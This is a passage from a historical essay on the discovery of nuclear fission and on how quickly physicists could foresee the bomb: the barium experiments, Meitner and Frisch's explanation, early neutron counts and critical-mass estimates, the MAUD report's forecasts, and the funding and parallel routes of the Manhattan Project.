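In Paris, Irène Curie and Pavle Savitch were studying a substance with a half-life of 3.5 hours. They first took it for actinium, element 89. By July 1938 they had shown that it was not actinium and that it behaved almost exactly like lanthanum, element 57. It was in fact lanthanum, but they did not conclude this because they could partly separate it from ordinary lanthanum by repeated crystallization, which should be impossible for two forms of one element. Segrè guessed that their sample also contained yttrium, another fission product, and that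 they were separating the yttrium from the lanthanum. Savitch later indicated that he would soon have found the answer if someone had reminded him of Noddack's paper.

Theorists also had a near miss, although hindsight has probably made it seem closer than it was. In 1938 Katharine Way, Wheeler's first doctoral student, found that her equations for a spinning, highly charged nucleus had no solution when it turned too fast. She and Wheeler concluded that the model had failed. Shells and Pebbles' *The Discovery of Fission and Katharine Way* (2025) traces how Wheeler's account changed. In the 1970s he gave sensible reasons for not having pursued the result. By the 1990s he was writing that they might have thought of fission if they had followed Way's lead, and he placed the episode several years before the discovery instead of months. A breakdown in the equations looks like a clue only to someone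 who already knows that nuclei can split, which is a reason to be cautious about the other near misses too.

### Barium

Hahn did not believe the Paris results, and in 1938 he set out to check them. Germany's annexation of Austria in March had cost Meitner the protection of her Austrian passport, and in July she fled Berlin, eventually reaching Sweden. In November Hahn and Strassmann reported new substances that they took for isotopes of radium, element 88. A uranium nucleus would have to emit two alpha particles to become radium, and slow neutrons seemed to bring far too little energy for that. Meitner urgently asked them to test the "radium" again, and according to Sime this request led directly to the discovery.

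Hahn and Strassmann had far too few atoms to see or weigh, so they could follow them only by their radioactivity. Chemists in this position add a visible amount of a similar element, called a carrier, and check whether the radioactivity stays with it. Radium behaves much like barium, so they used barium as the carrier.

Hahn and Strassmann (1939), in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, described the tests in roughly this order:

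1. They dissolved the irradiated uranium, added barium and made it settle out as barium chloride. The activity came down with it. Uranium that had not been irradiated, with an activity of about 400,000 counts a minute, left only 14 in the barium, so the method was not picking up uranium or its usual decay products.
2. From the way the activity faded they picked out three substances, with half-lives of about 14 minutes, 86 minutes and 12 days. Only radium or barium would behave this way chemically, and they had so far set barium aside as too unlikely.
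3. They tried to separate the activity from the barium by letting crystals form slowly. Radium collects in the first crystals. The activity stayed evenly spread.
4. They ran the same procedure on known isotopes of radium, and these concentrated as expected.
5. They mixed a known radium isotope with the 12-day substance in one solution and crystallized them together. The radium concentrated and the other substance did not.

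The last test is the most convincing because both substances went through the same crystallization, so any fault in the procedure would have affected both. It showed that the "radium" was barium. A similar comparison showed that the "actinium" it decayed into was lanthanum, as the Paris results had suggested.

Even then Hahn and Strassmann hesitated. They wrote that as chemists they ought to rename the products, but that as nuclear chemists they could not yet bring themselves to "take such a drastic step". They also noticed that the mass numbers of barium and element 43, 138 and 101, add up to 239, the mass number of uranium plus one neutron. A split into two lighter nuclei was the right idea, but element 43 could not be the second nucleus, because the proton numbers, 56 and 43, add up to 99 instead of 92. In the original they wrote element 43 as "Ma", for masurium, the Noddacks' name for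 it, though they did not cite Ida Noddack's paper.

The journal received the article on 22 December 1938, without Meitner's name on it. Sime explains that it would have been politically impossible for Hahn and Strassmann to publish with a Jewish exile, and that her omission later made a joint achievement look like a discovery by chemists that physicists merely interpreted.

### The explanation

Hahn had written to Meitner about the barium on 19 December. She read the letter in Kungälv, Sweden, where she was spending Christmas with her nephew Otto Frisch, who worked at Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. In *An Act of Creation*, Stuewer (2013) reconstructs their conversation from Frisch's later recollections and dates it to about 24 December. Frisch suspected a mistake, but Meitner said Hahn was too good a chemist for that.

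They agreed that a neutron could not chip such a large piece off a nucleus. They thought of the nucleus as a drop of liquid, an idea Gamow had introduced ten years earlier. Surface tension would hold the nucleus together, while the repulsion between its protons would push it apart. Frisch estimated that these forces would cancel at about 100 protons. Uranium has 92, so it would be barely stable, and the energy from one captured neutron might set it wobbling until it stretched, formed a waist and split in two.

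The liquid-drop picture also explained why Gamow's barrier did not rule out fission. The barrier calculation assumes that a finished fragment must escape from a nucleus that keeps its shape. In a drop, the whole nucleus changes shape, so there is no fragment for the barrier to hold back until the drop is already splitting. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939), Meitner and Frisch therefore described the process as essentially classical.

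They then estimated the energy in two ways. Frisch started from the electrical repulsion. In modern figures, take a barium nucleus with 56 protons and a krypton nucleus with 36, with their centres about 14 femtometres apart (a femtometre is a millionth of a nanometre). The energy of their repulsion, in millions of electronvolts, is about

1.44 × 56 × 36 ÷ 14 ≈ 207.

Meitner started from the masses of nuclei, which she knew more or less by heart. Two middle-sized nuclei weigh slightly less than the uranium nucleus they come from, and the missing mass, about a fifth of a proton's, appears as energy. This energy is a little under a million electronvolts for each of the roughly 240 protons and neutrons, or about 200 million in all.

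The agreement mattered because the estimates were independent. Frisch calculated how much energy the fragments would carry as they flew apart, and Meitner calculated how much energy was available to supply it. If her figure had been 20 million electron volts, the explanation would have failed.

None of the ideas Meitner and Frisch used to explain fission was new. Stuewer argues that they saw the explanation because they came from separate traditions. Physicists in Berlin and Leipzig had used the liquid-drop model to calculate the masses of nuclei at rest, and Meitner had heard Heisenberg present his curve in 1933. Bohr's group in Copenhagen studied what happens when a nucleus is hit, and Frisch had drawn the pictures for Bohr's lectures. Bohr had argued in 1936 that an incoming neutron shares its energy among all the particles in the nucleus, which a wobbling drop requires. But he thought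 of the vibrating nucleus as an elastic solid and expected more energetic collisions to knock out more and more single particles.

Frisch told Bohr about fission on 3 January 1939. Anderson (1973), in *Three questions about the sustained nuclear chain reaction*, quotes Frisch's memory that Bohr struck his head and said, "Oh what fools we have been." Four days later Bohr sailed for New York. Frisch looked for the fragments with an ionization chamber and saw their pulses at about three in the morning on 13 January. According to Frisch and Wheeler, in *The discovery of fission*, the fragments produce more than ten times as much ionization as anything physicists had known before, so they are very easy to see once someone looks for them.

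Anderson describes the first American fission experiments in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*. He was a graduate student at Columbia, where Fermi had just arrived after winning a Nobel Prize partly for discovering new elements that turned out not to exist. On 25 January Anderson tried to repeat the experiment with the university's cyclotron, but it was working badly, so he and John Dunning used a radon and beryllium source like those used in Rome. They saw the pulses that evening. The next day Bohr and Fermi announced fission at a conference in Washington, and some of the physicists there rushed to telephone their laboratories. Merle Tuve repeated the experiment in his Washington laboratory within hours and showed it to the other participants that night. Much of this equipment had been available for years, and Pearson points out that the experiment would have been no harder in 1935.

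### If fission had been found in 1935

Segrè and his Rome colleague Edoardo Amaldi both thought that someone could have discovered fission in 1935. Pearson believes that discovering it even two years earlier would almost certainly have changed the war. He suggests that both sides might have had nuclear weapons earlier, that fear of the weapons might have prevented the war and left the Nazi government in place, or that each side might have attacked the other's installations and started the war sooner.

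Several physicists were grateful for the delay. Teller thought that if fission had been discovered in 1933, Germany and the Soviet Union would have been well ahead by 1939, and the United States would probably not have been first. His date is too early, since Fermi's group first bombarded uranium in 1934. Bernstein wrote in Inference that an arms race beginning in 1934 was one "we might have lost", because the American project depended so much on refugees like Fermi, who was still in Italy. Wheeler called the blindness of the 1930s a blessing. But his brother was killed in Italy in late 1944, and according to Shells and Pebbles, Wheeler was haunted for the rest of his life by the thought that having the bomb a few months earlier might have saved his brother.

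These are guesses, and they mostly assume that an earlier discovery would have brought the bomb forward by about the same amount. If fission had been discovered in January 1935 and the bomb had still taken six years and seven months, it would have been ready in August 1941, before the United States entered the war. That is probably too early for an American bomb, because the American programme depended on wartime spending, and it is hard to imagine any government approving that much in 1937. Germany was already rearming and might have moved faster, but it too would have needed to build an enormous industry. More likely, the bomb would have arrived less than four years earlier, and the world would have had a longer warning between the discovery and the bomb.

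Other steps would not have caused much delay. Ord notes that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934, independently of Szilard. After the news of fission, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week.

Chance determined when fission was discovered, but only within a few years. The discovery could hardly have come before 1934, because physicists needed neutrons and someone had to try them on uranium. In 1935 it would also have been harder to explain, since Bohr had not yet published his account of how a neutron's energy is shared within a nucleus. Curie and Savitch already had lanthanum in July 1938, so fission would probably not have gone undiscovered much beyond 1939 even if Hahn and Strassmann had given up. If an experimenter had forgotten a piece of foil, the discovery could have come about four years earlier.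 The bomb would probably have been brought forward by less, though in the late 1930s even one or two years might have decided which country built it first.

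## How soon after fission could physicists tell that a bomb was possible?

It took physicists fourteen or thirty months, depending on how much evidence one requires. In January 1939 they knew that each fission released about 200 million electronvolts. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls calculated that a piece of uranium-235 small enough to hold in one hand would explode, but they had to guess the most important number in the calculation. In July 1941, after another year of work in Britain, the MAUD committee told the British government that a bomb was practicable. Before making either estimate, physicists had to find out whether fission released neutrons.

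### Fermi's 10%

After hearing about fission in Princeton, Szilard spent about a week in bed with a fever. Meanwhile, Fermi talked about the possibility of a chain reaction at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard wanted to keep the subject secret. According to his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to warn Fermi that uranium very likely emitted neutrons when it split, and that this could lead to a chain reaction and to bombs. Rabi told him a few days later that Fermi had said "Nuts!" in reply.

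The two of them went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission emitted neutrons and that someone could therefore make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if a doctor gave him those odds of dying of pneumonia, he would get excited.

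Fermi was estimating the chance that fission emits enough neutrons for a chain reaction, not the chance of a bomb, let alone a bomb by a certain date. It is slightly unclear whether his 10% referred to the release of any neutrons at all or only of enough neutrons. The second seems likelier, because Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the participants' papers, that Fermi thought a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough.

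Szilard is the only source for the figure. He told the story late in life, after Fermi had died and events had settled their argument in Szilard's favour. The general disagreement is easier to believe than the exact number. Two days after Szilard wrote to Joliot about secrecy, Fermi wrote to Joliot about fission and didn't mention secrecy.

Yudkowsky reads the remark as a failed forecast and counts Fermi's doubts among the errors of eminent scientists. Szilard thought fission very likely to emit neutrons because the fragments would have a surplus of them, and Fermi could have reasoned the same way. Fission does emit neutrons, and if "very likely" meant 90%, the result favoured Szilard's judgement over Fermi's by nine to one. But Szilard had also had high hopes for beryllium and indium, which had failed, and anyone who had tracked his predictions up to January 1939 would have discounted the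 next one.

The other reading is that 10% was a reasonable probability and "remote possibility" was a bad name for it. There was also a physical reason for doubt, because a fragment can turn surplus neutrons into protons instead of releasing them, as Hahn and Strassmann's barium did when it decayed into lanthanum. Even if some neutrons came out, there might be too few to make up for the losses.

The second reading fits Fermi's behaviour better, although 10% was probably too low for what he knew. He set up an experiment to look for the neutrons almost at once. By one account that Weart cites, he had already worked out roughly how big a hole a kilogram of uranium would make in Manhattan. In March he spoke to representatives of the US Navy. According to *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the official American account published in August 1945, he told them that slow neutrons might produce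 a controllable reaction and fast neutrons an explosive one, but warned that the data might be too poor for accurate predictions.

Fermi's mistake was to treat a small probability as a reason to play the danger down. Szilard said that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean making little of the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could have agreed that the probability was 10% and still disagreed about how to respond to it.

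### Counting the neutrons

The experiment was difficult because it takes many neutrons to cause a few fissions, and the new neutrons are hard to distinguish from the original ones. Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn avoided this problem by causing the fissions with slow neutrons and using a detector that responded only to fast ones. Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, reported about 50 pulses a minute when slow neutrons could reach 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide. When they blocked the slow neutrons with a sheet of cadmium, the count fell to 5. The other 45 pulses had to come from fast neutrons that the uranium emitted.

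They still needed to know how many fissions had produced those pulses. They replaced the first detector with a chamber lined with uranium oxide, which recorded 45 fissions a minute. Fragments can escape only from the surface layer of such a lining. That layer weighed 0.13 grams, so 2.3 kilograms of the oxide would have had about 800,000 fissions a minute. After allowing for neutrons that missed the detector or passed through it undetected, they calculated that each fission released about two neutrons. They called this "only a rough estimate" and were confident of little more than the order of magnitude. Fermi, Anderson and a colleague got consistent results from a different experiment, using a neutron source borrowed from Szilard.

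In Paris, Joliot had formed a team with Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski to look for the same neutrons and measure their energy, as Europhysics News describes. They announced the discovery in March, while the New York group was still arguing about whether to publish. In April they estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true value is about 2.5, between the New York and Paris estimates. According to Weart, the Paris figure convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. By May, Adler and von Halban (1939) were already discussing the danger that a large mass of uranium might explode once a reaction began, in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus*.

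The difference between two and three and a half neutrons per fission matters because neutrons are lost at every stage. Suppose that 60% of the neutrons that enter uranium nuclei cause fission, and that a quarter of all neutrons escape or are absorbed by other materials. The multiplication factor k is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45, times the number of neutrons per fission. With two neutrons per fission, k is 0.9 and the reaction dies out. With two and a half, k is 1.1 and the reaction grows slowly. With three and a half, k is 1.6 and almost any reasonable arrangement would work. These loss figures are only illustrative, but with losses like these, the two laboratories' results implied opposite conclusions about whether a chain reaction could sustain itself.

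The New York group next tried to compare the number of neutrons uranium emits with the number it absorbs. Anderson, Fermi and Szilard (1939), in *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium*, described a tank holding 540 litres of water with a neutron source in the middle. A manganese salt in the water became radioactive in proportion to the number of slow neutrons. Around the source stood 52 cans, which were either empty or held about 200 kilograms of uranium oxide in total. The manganese became about 10% more radioactive when the cans held uranium oxide.

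The uranium was absorbing about half of the source's neutrons, so for every 100 neutrons from the source, it absorbed 50 and must have released 60, or 1.2 for each one absorbed. Anderson and colleagues thought the real figure might be as high as 1.5, because uranium also captures some neutrons at intermediate speeds as they slow down, and these rarely cause fission. At 1.5, a reactor can lose a third of its neutrons elsewhere and still sustain a chain reaction, compared with only a sixth at 1.2.

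They concluded that a chain reaction was possible in some material that slowed neutrons without absorbing many of them. They called it "quite uncertain" whether water would work. Water absorbs neutrons, but with less water the neutrons slow down less quickly, so the uranium absorbs more of them at intermediate speeds. By Szilard's account, the group had believed that water would work until George Placzek, a visiting physicist, explained this problem. Placzek recommended helium, which Fermi thought so impractical that he called it "Placzek's helium" from then on. Szilard began to think about graphite instead, and some simple calculations in early July encouraged him.

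By the summer of 1939 a reactor looked promising, but a bomb had begun to look harder because of a result Bohr had worked out that spring.

### Why uranium-235 first made a bomb look less likely

Natural uranium split when slow neutrons hit it, but it strongly absorbed neutrons of certain intermediate speeds without splitting. Bohr explained this by arguing that the common isotope, uranium-238, did most of the absorbing and the rare one, uranium-235, did the splitting.

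His reason was that neutrons in a nucleus bind more tightly in pairs. Uranium-235 has 143 neutrons, an odd number, so an added neutron completes a pair and releases enough energy to split the nucleus, even if it arrived slowly. Uranium-238 has 146, so an added neutron is left unpaired and releases less energy. The nucleus then splits only if the neutron arrives fast enough to supply the rest. Experimenters confirmed the argument in 1940, when they separated a tiny sample of uranium-235.

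This was an obstacle to making a bomb. Only one uranium atom in 140 was uranium-235, the useful isotope, and the other 139 absorbed neutrons that could have split it. The obvious remedy was to remove them, but *Statement Of The Problem* notes that in 1940 nobody had separated isotopes on a large scale except those of hydrogen. Uranium's isotopes are harder to separate because uranium-238 is only about 1% heavier than uranium-235, whereas heavy hydrogen weighs twice as much as ordinary hydrogen.

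This was the background to Bohr's remark that a bomb would mean turning the United States into "one huge factory". Ord compares the remark with the actual American programme, which at its peak took about 0.4% of the country's economic output, 0.2% of its workers and 0.02% of its land. Separating isotopes accounted for about 60% of the budget. When Bohr saw the scale of the programme, he joked that he had been right. He had correctly identified isotope separation as the main difficulty, but he overestimated the effort required by a factor of several hundred. He could hardly have done better without knowing how much uranium-235 a bomb needed.

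Most physicists in 1939 were picturing a different kind of bomb, made of tons of natural uranium. Weart points out that Joliot's team, Bohr and Fermi all thought a bomb was unlikely to come for many years, if ever, and that they were entirely right about a bomb of that kind.

### From tonnes to a pound

Physics Today's *a reader inquires origin of critical mass* dates the first published estimate of a critical mass to 1 May 1939, when Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot, published one of three papers from that spring on the conditions for a chain reaction. Perrin estimated about 40 tonnes, or 12 if a layer of other material reflected escaping neutrons back in. Reed, in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, shows that this estimate was for uranium oxide with the natural mixture of isotopes, although Ord describes it as one for uranium-235.

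Perrin's estimate of 40 tonnes was for natural uranium oxide, while the estimate of a pound ten months later was for uranium-235. The drop is therefore not evidence that physicists were guessing. Perrin's own figure was too low, since fast neutrons cannot sustain a chain reaction in any amount of natural uranium oxide.

*Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) counts at least seven attempts at the calculation during those years, including one in 1939 by Werner Heisenberg, who was interested in reactors. Peierls made the most important attempt. Reed, in *Rudolf Peierls’ 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, calls it the first detailed analysis of the physics and says the journal received it on 14 June 1939. Peierls worked out a formula for fast neutrons in a pure material that splits readily, but he put no numbers into it because physicists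 knew the necessary quantities only roughly.

The formula then went unused for about eight months. Frisch moved to Birmingham, where Peierls was already working, in the summer of 1939. Reed (2025) writes in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* that around February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if one had a large piece of pure uranium-235.

To calculate the critical radius, Frisch and Peierls needed the average distance a neutron travels through the metal before it hits a nucleus. The radius is a fixed multiple of this distance, 0.8 in their calculation. The distance depends on the cross-section, the effective size of the target each nucleus presents to a neutron. Nobody had measured the cross-section of uranium-235 for fast neutrons, because nobody had enough uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls argued on theoretical grounds that almost every collision would cause a fission, and chose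 a value accordingly. They got a critical radius of 2.1 centimetres, which gives a sphere the size of a golf ball, and a mass of 600 grams. Ord quotes the reaction that the mass was "something like a pound or two" instead of tons.

The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, nearly eighty times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. Reed attributes the error to the cross-section they used, which was much too high. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, argues that their choice was "not unreasonable at the time". Their error in the radius was only a factor of a little over four, because mass increases with the cube of the radius.

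### Why the new question changed the answer

Frisch and Peierls began their memorandum by saying that earlier arguments had "seemed to exclude" a bomb. They accepted those arguments. In a block of ordinary uranium, fast neutrons lose speed in collisions until uranium-238 captures them, so there is no chain reaction. Adding water or a similar substance might prevent this by slowing neutrons quickly past the speeds at which they are captured. They doubted that water would work, but even if it did, a slow neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach its next nucleus. That is long enough for the uranium to fly apart, so the explosion would be about as strong as an ordinary one.

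Nearly pure uranium-235 contains too little uranium-238 to capture many neutrons, so the neutrons don't need to be slowed down. Each one can cause another fission at the speed it had when it was released. The physicists calculated that the number of neutrons would multiply by e (about 2.7) every four billionths of a second, some 25,000 times faster than with slow neutrons. A considerable part of the energy would be released before the metal had time to expand.

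The same step also weakened Bohr's objection. The factory he had in mind would need to be enormous if a bomb required tons of separated uranium, but perhaps not if it required only a pound. Frisch and Peierls could not estimate the cost reliably, but they thought it "certainly not prohibitive".

It is strange that nobody had asked sooner how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. Fermi had mentioned an explosive reaction with fast neutrons to the Navy in March 1939, Bohr's argument about uranium-235 was public that spring, and Peierls had his formula by June. Physicists probably saw no point in calculating the amount because they thought separation hopeless, and without that figure they went on thinking so. The memorandum says that all the theoretical data were already in print, which made Frisch and Peierls fear that the Germans might have had the same idea. A physicist who asked the question could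 have made the estimate in the summer of 1939, about six months after the discovery of fission.

Such an estimate would still have depended on a guess, as Frisch and Peierls admitted theirs did. They rightly proposed separating a small amount of uranium-235 and measuring its properties.

American physicists were much less certain at this stage. According to *Statement Of The Problem*, in the summer of 1940 they commonly put the critical size between one and a hundred kilograms, and thought it might well be too large to be practical. They concentrated on showing that a slow reaction would work in graphite, which they expected to take about a year and $100,000. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, says that Mark Oliphant visited Fermi in the spring of 1941 and found that he had no interest in bombs and wanted to know whether a reactor would work. By her account, Fermi did not come to believe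 that a bomb was possible until about two years after his argument with Szilard.

### The MAUD report

The British government gave the memorandum to a committee under the physicist George Thomson, which included James Chadwick. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not be members, so Thomson made them consultants. In its report, the MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" and had become steadily more convinced.

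The committee could not check its conclusions by testing a small bomb first, because anything below the critical mass would not explode, and producing even one critical mass would take a great deal of time and money. It admitted that it was unsure of the critical size, but thought an error large enough to overturn its conclusions "most unlikely".

*Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) compares the wartime figures with modern measurements and shows how the estimates developed. The MAUD figure it gives is for the critical mass. The MAUD committee's figure for a complete bomb was 25 pounds, or about 11 kilograms, which Ord rounds to 10.

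| Date | Who made the estimate | Material | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Perrin | Natural uranium oxide | 40 tonnes, or 12 with a reflector |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | Uranium-235 | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1940 | American physicists | Uranium-235 | 1–100 kg |
| July 1941 | MAUD committee | Uranium-235 | 9 kg "most likely", 43 kg "pessimistic" |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences committee | Uranium-235 | 2–100 kg |
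| March 1943 | Los Alamos | Uranium-235 | About 60 kg |
| Modern value | | Uranium-235 | 46 kg |

The true figure was just above the MAUD range. The American ranges included it, but a range of 2 to 100 kilograms is too wide to help much in planning a factory. The committee was right that its error would not affect the main conclusion, because an aircraft can still carry a bomb that needs 46 kilograms, even though it is much more expensive than one that needs 9.

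The rest of the committee's forecasts can be compared with the Hiroshima bomb, which used uranium-235. The outcomes below come mostly from Ord.

| | MAUD report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Material for one bomb | 10–11 kg of uranium-235 | 64 kg of uranium, 80% of it uranium-235 |
| Energy of the explosion | 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons |
| Cost of the separation plant | £5 million ($20 million) | At least $870 million |
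| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million |
| Material for the first bomb ready | End of 1943 | Summer 1945 |

The committee's energy forecast was better than it looks. It expected roughly 350 tons of TNT from each kilogram of uranium, and the real bomb gave about 200. The explosion was larger than expected mainly because the bomb contained much more uranium. Its designers also used more than they strictly needed, so the committee's estimate of 10 kilograms was slightly closer than the comparison suggests.

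The plant cost over forty times the committee's estimate, and higher output does not explain the difference. The committee had priced a plant that would produce about a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. By the end of the war the Americans were producing enough enriched uranium for one bomb every two months, which also comes to about a kilogram a day.

Part of the gap was due to haste. The Americans did not know which separation method would work, so they built plants for several at once. But by Ord's figures, even the plant that used the committee's preferred method cost about $440 million to build, some twenty times the estimate for the whole job. The committee had done almost all it could in the laboratory, but nobody had ever built a factory of this kind.

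The committee's forecast of the date was closer. It allowed about two and a half years from the summer of 1941, provided that nothing entirely unforeseen went wrong, and the bomb took four. The project had full American backing for just under three of those years, which is not far from the forecast, although the Americans spent vastly more money.

The committee also misjudged plutonium, an artificial element that reactors can produce from uranium-238. OSTI's *The MAUD Report* notes that the committee dismissed it, but the first bomb tested, in July 1945, used plutonium. Ord puts the cost of the uranium route at about three times that of the plutonium route.

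### Which quantities physicists foresaw well

Physicists' estimates were most accurate for quantities they could measure on a few atoms. Within weeks, they had the correct energy for a single fission. Their first counts of neutrons per fission were off by less than half, and Frisch and Peierls used 2.3, which is close to the modern value. The critical mass was harder to estimate because it depended on the behavior of fast neutrons in a material that nobody had. Over sixteen months, the estimate improved from nearly eighty times too low to about five times too low. The cost estimates were the least accurate. Cost depended on factories and very little on physics, so better nuclear data would not have helped much.

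The errors in mass, cost and time all made the bomb look easier to build than it was, which may have helped to bring it about. The low estimate of critical mass was probably not decisive, since the committee also considered 43 kilograms and still recommended going ahead. The low cost estimate could well have been decisive. The committee called £5 million a "very large expenditure", and Britain in 1941 probably would not have started on a plant it knew would cost over £200 million. The United States was already paying for the work by the time anyone knew the real figure.

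## How was the bomb built within six and a half years of the discovery?

By July 1941 the MAUD committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible, and the pace then depended mostly on how much a government was willing to spend. Ord divides the American programme into three periods, and the table shows the spending and results for each.

| Period | Government commitment | Spending | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
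| January to October 1939 | None | Very little; Szilard worked on borrowed money | Neutrons from fission counted |
| October 1939 to September 1942 | Minor | About $15 million | Plutonium discovered, small reactor experiments |
| September 1942 to August 1945 | Major | About $1.8 billion | First reactor, factories, first bombs |

Ord rounds the first period to half a year, although it lasted about nine months. In 1944 the Army spent about $2.5 million a day on the Manhattan Project, according to Wellerstein's history of it. Every six days it spent as much on the bomb as the government had spent in the three years before September 1942.

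### How the government came to commit itself

In the summer of 1939 Szilard wanted perhaps 50 tons of graphite and 5 tons of uranium, at a cost of around $35,000, to find out whether a reactor would work. Columbia was reluctant to pay, and the Army and Navy refused. According to OSTI, he and Wigner drove to Einstein's summer house on Long Island on 16 July, and over the next two weeks he helped Einstein draft a letter to President Roosevelt. The letter warned of a German bomb and asked for support for uranium research. Sachs delivered it on 11 October, and ten days later a new Uranium Committee held its first meeting.

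Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, argues that the letter made little difference to the date of the bomb, though popular accounts often treat it as the start of the Manhattan Project. The committee paid for experiments on whether reactors and bombs were feasible, but by early 1941 it had failed to convince the officials who ran wartime science that a bomb was worth trying to build. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein suggests that without the letter, another part of the government, such as the Naval Research Laboratory, would have set up a similar committee.

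Ord gives Szilard more credit, saying he played the largest role in getting the government involved. Both views could be right, because the involvement he obtained was far too small to produce a bomb. Wellerstein also allows that the committee may have kept some scientists working on uranium who would otherwise have moved to other war work. Without the letter, the first reactor might have come somewhat later.

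Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, had doubts because separating uranium-235 would be extraordinarily difficult and they expected the war to need every available scientist. The British estimate changed Bush's mind after Mark Oliphant flew over to press it on the Americans. Szilard later said that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one.

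Bush took control of the work from the Uranium Committee in late 1941. By the summer of 1942 he was recommending an all-out effort, and the Army Corps of Engineers took over construction. In September the Army put the project under Leslie Groves, an engineer who had helped build the Pentagon. He obtained the highest priority of any American wartime project. In December Bush asked Roosevelt for $400 million. Roosevelt agreed, apparently without consulting anyone else, and Wellerstein thinks that a more ordinary review could easily have delayed or stopped the project.

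Secrecy also removed a possible source of delay. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes Bush's warning to Roosevelt that defending the request for funds before Congress would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The cost then rose to about $2 billion with almost no outside scrutiny.

Bush had told Roosevelt that bomb production would start around the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945. He was about half a year too early, and he underestimated the cost by a factor of five. Wellerstein calls the accuracy of the date partly a coincidence, because the project did not go as Bush had planned. A simpler reason may be that Groves could spend more whenever the work fell behind, so Bush's errors showed up mostly in the cost rather than the date.

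### The first reactor

Two weeks before Bush's request, on 2 December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Their reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of about 350 tonnes of graphite containing some 42 tonnes of uranium metal and uranium oxide, according to Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*

The arrangement of the uranium and graphite mattered as much as the amounts. In an even mixture of graphite and natural uranium, k stays below 1 however large the pile is. Fermi and Szilard had each realized in July 1939 that such a mixture would waste neutrons, and Szilard then proposed placing separate lumps of uranium throughout the graphite. Neutrons that leave a lump slow down in the graphite, away from the uranium-238 that would capture many of them at intermediate speeds.

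The result did not surprise insiders. In mid-1942 Fermi's team had built a smaller pile that multiplied neutrons, although it still needed an outside source to keep going. So by the time the Army took over the project, there was good evidence that a chain reaction would work, though no one had yet sustained one.

Reactors could also make plutonium, which fissions at least as readily as uranium-235. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two without the enormous plants needed to separate isotopes. Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley isolated it in early 1941, a year after Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum.

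Planning for much larger reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, began while the Chicago pile was still being built. The first started up in September 1944, twenty-one months after the Chicago experiment.

### Required steps and alternative routes

Ord sets out everything a country needed to build a bomb, and separates the steps that no country could avoid from those with alternatives. In simplified form:

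- Every programme needed the idea of fission, the idea of a chain reaction, a major political commitment and natural uranium.
- It then needed either enough uranium-235 or enough plutonium, and a bomb design that suited the material.
- To get uranium-235, it needed at least one workable method of separating isotopes.
- To get plutonium, it needed a reactor with an efficient layout, using either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons, and a chemical process for extracting the plutonium.

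A project's chance of finishing on time depends heavily on whether all of its parts must work or any one of them is enough. Suppose a project has three required steps, each with an 80% chance of being ready. The chance that all three are ready is 0.8³, or about 51%. If a single step instead has two independent methods, each with a 60% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why Groves paid for several methods at once.

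The Americans considered four methods of separating uranium isotopes. They dropped centrifuges, which spin a gas so that the heavier isotope drifts outward, and built plants for the other three at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, in case any of them failed. The electromagnetic plant began production in November 1943, very inefficiently at first, and needed so much wire that the Treasury lent over 12,000 tons of silver for its magnets. The gaseous diffusion plant could not begin processing gas until January 1945 because its membranes were so hard to make. Late in the war, engineers found that each method worked best at a different stage, so they linked the plants into a single production line.

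Pursuing both uranium and plutonium gave similar protection. In the summer of 1944, scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the simple type of bomb they had planned. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives compress the plutonium from all sides. Nobody had used explosives so precisely before, and Robert Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around the problem. If the laboratory had failed to solve it, the uranium bomb would still have been available.

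Ord finds it remarkable that two such different projects finished within three days of each other after three years of work, based on the dates of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Using the Trinity test instead of Nagasaki makes the gap three weeks, which is still small. Ord attributes the closeness partly to luck and partly to managers who put more money into whichever route was falling behind.

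With hindsight, the Americans might have saved most of the money by pursuing only plutonium. The uranium route was much more expensive and produced fewer bombs. Nobody could have known this in 1942, when the uranium bomb looked much simpler. Ord suggests that if the scientists had foreseen the trouble with plutonium, they might have abandoned that cheaper route.

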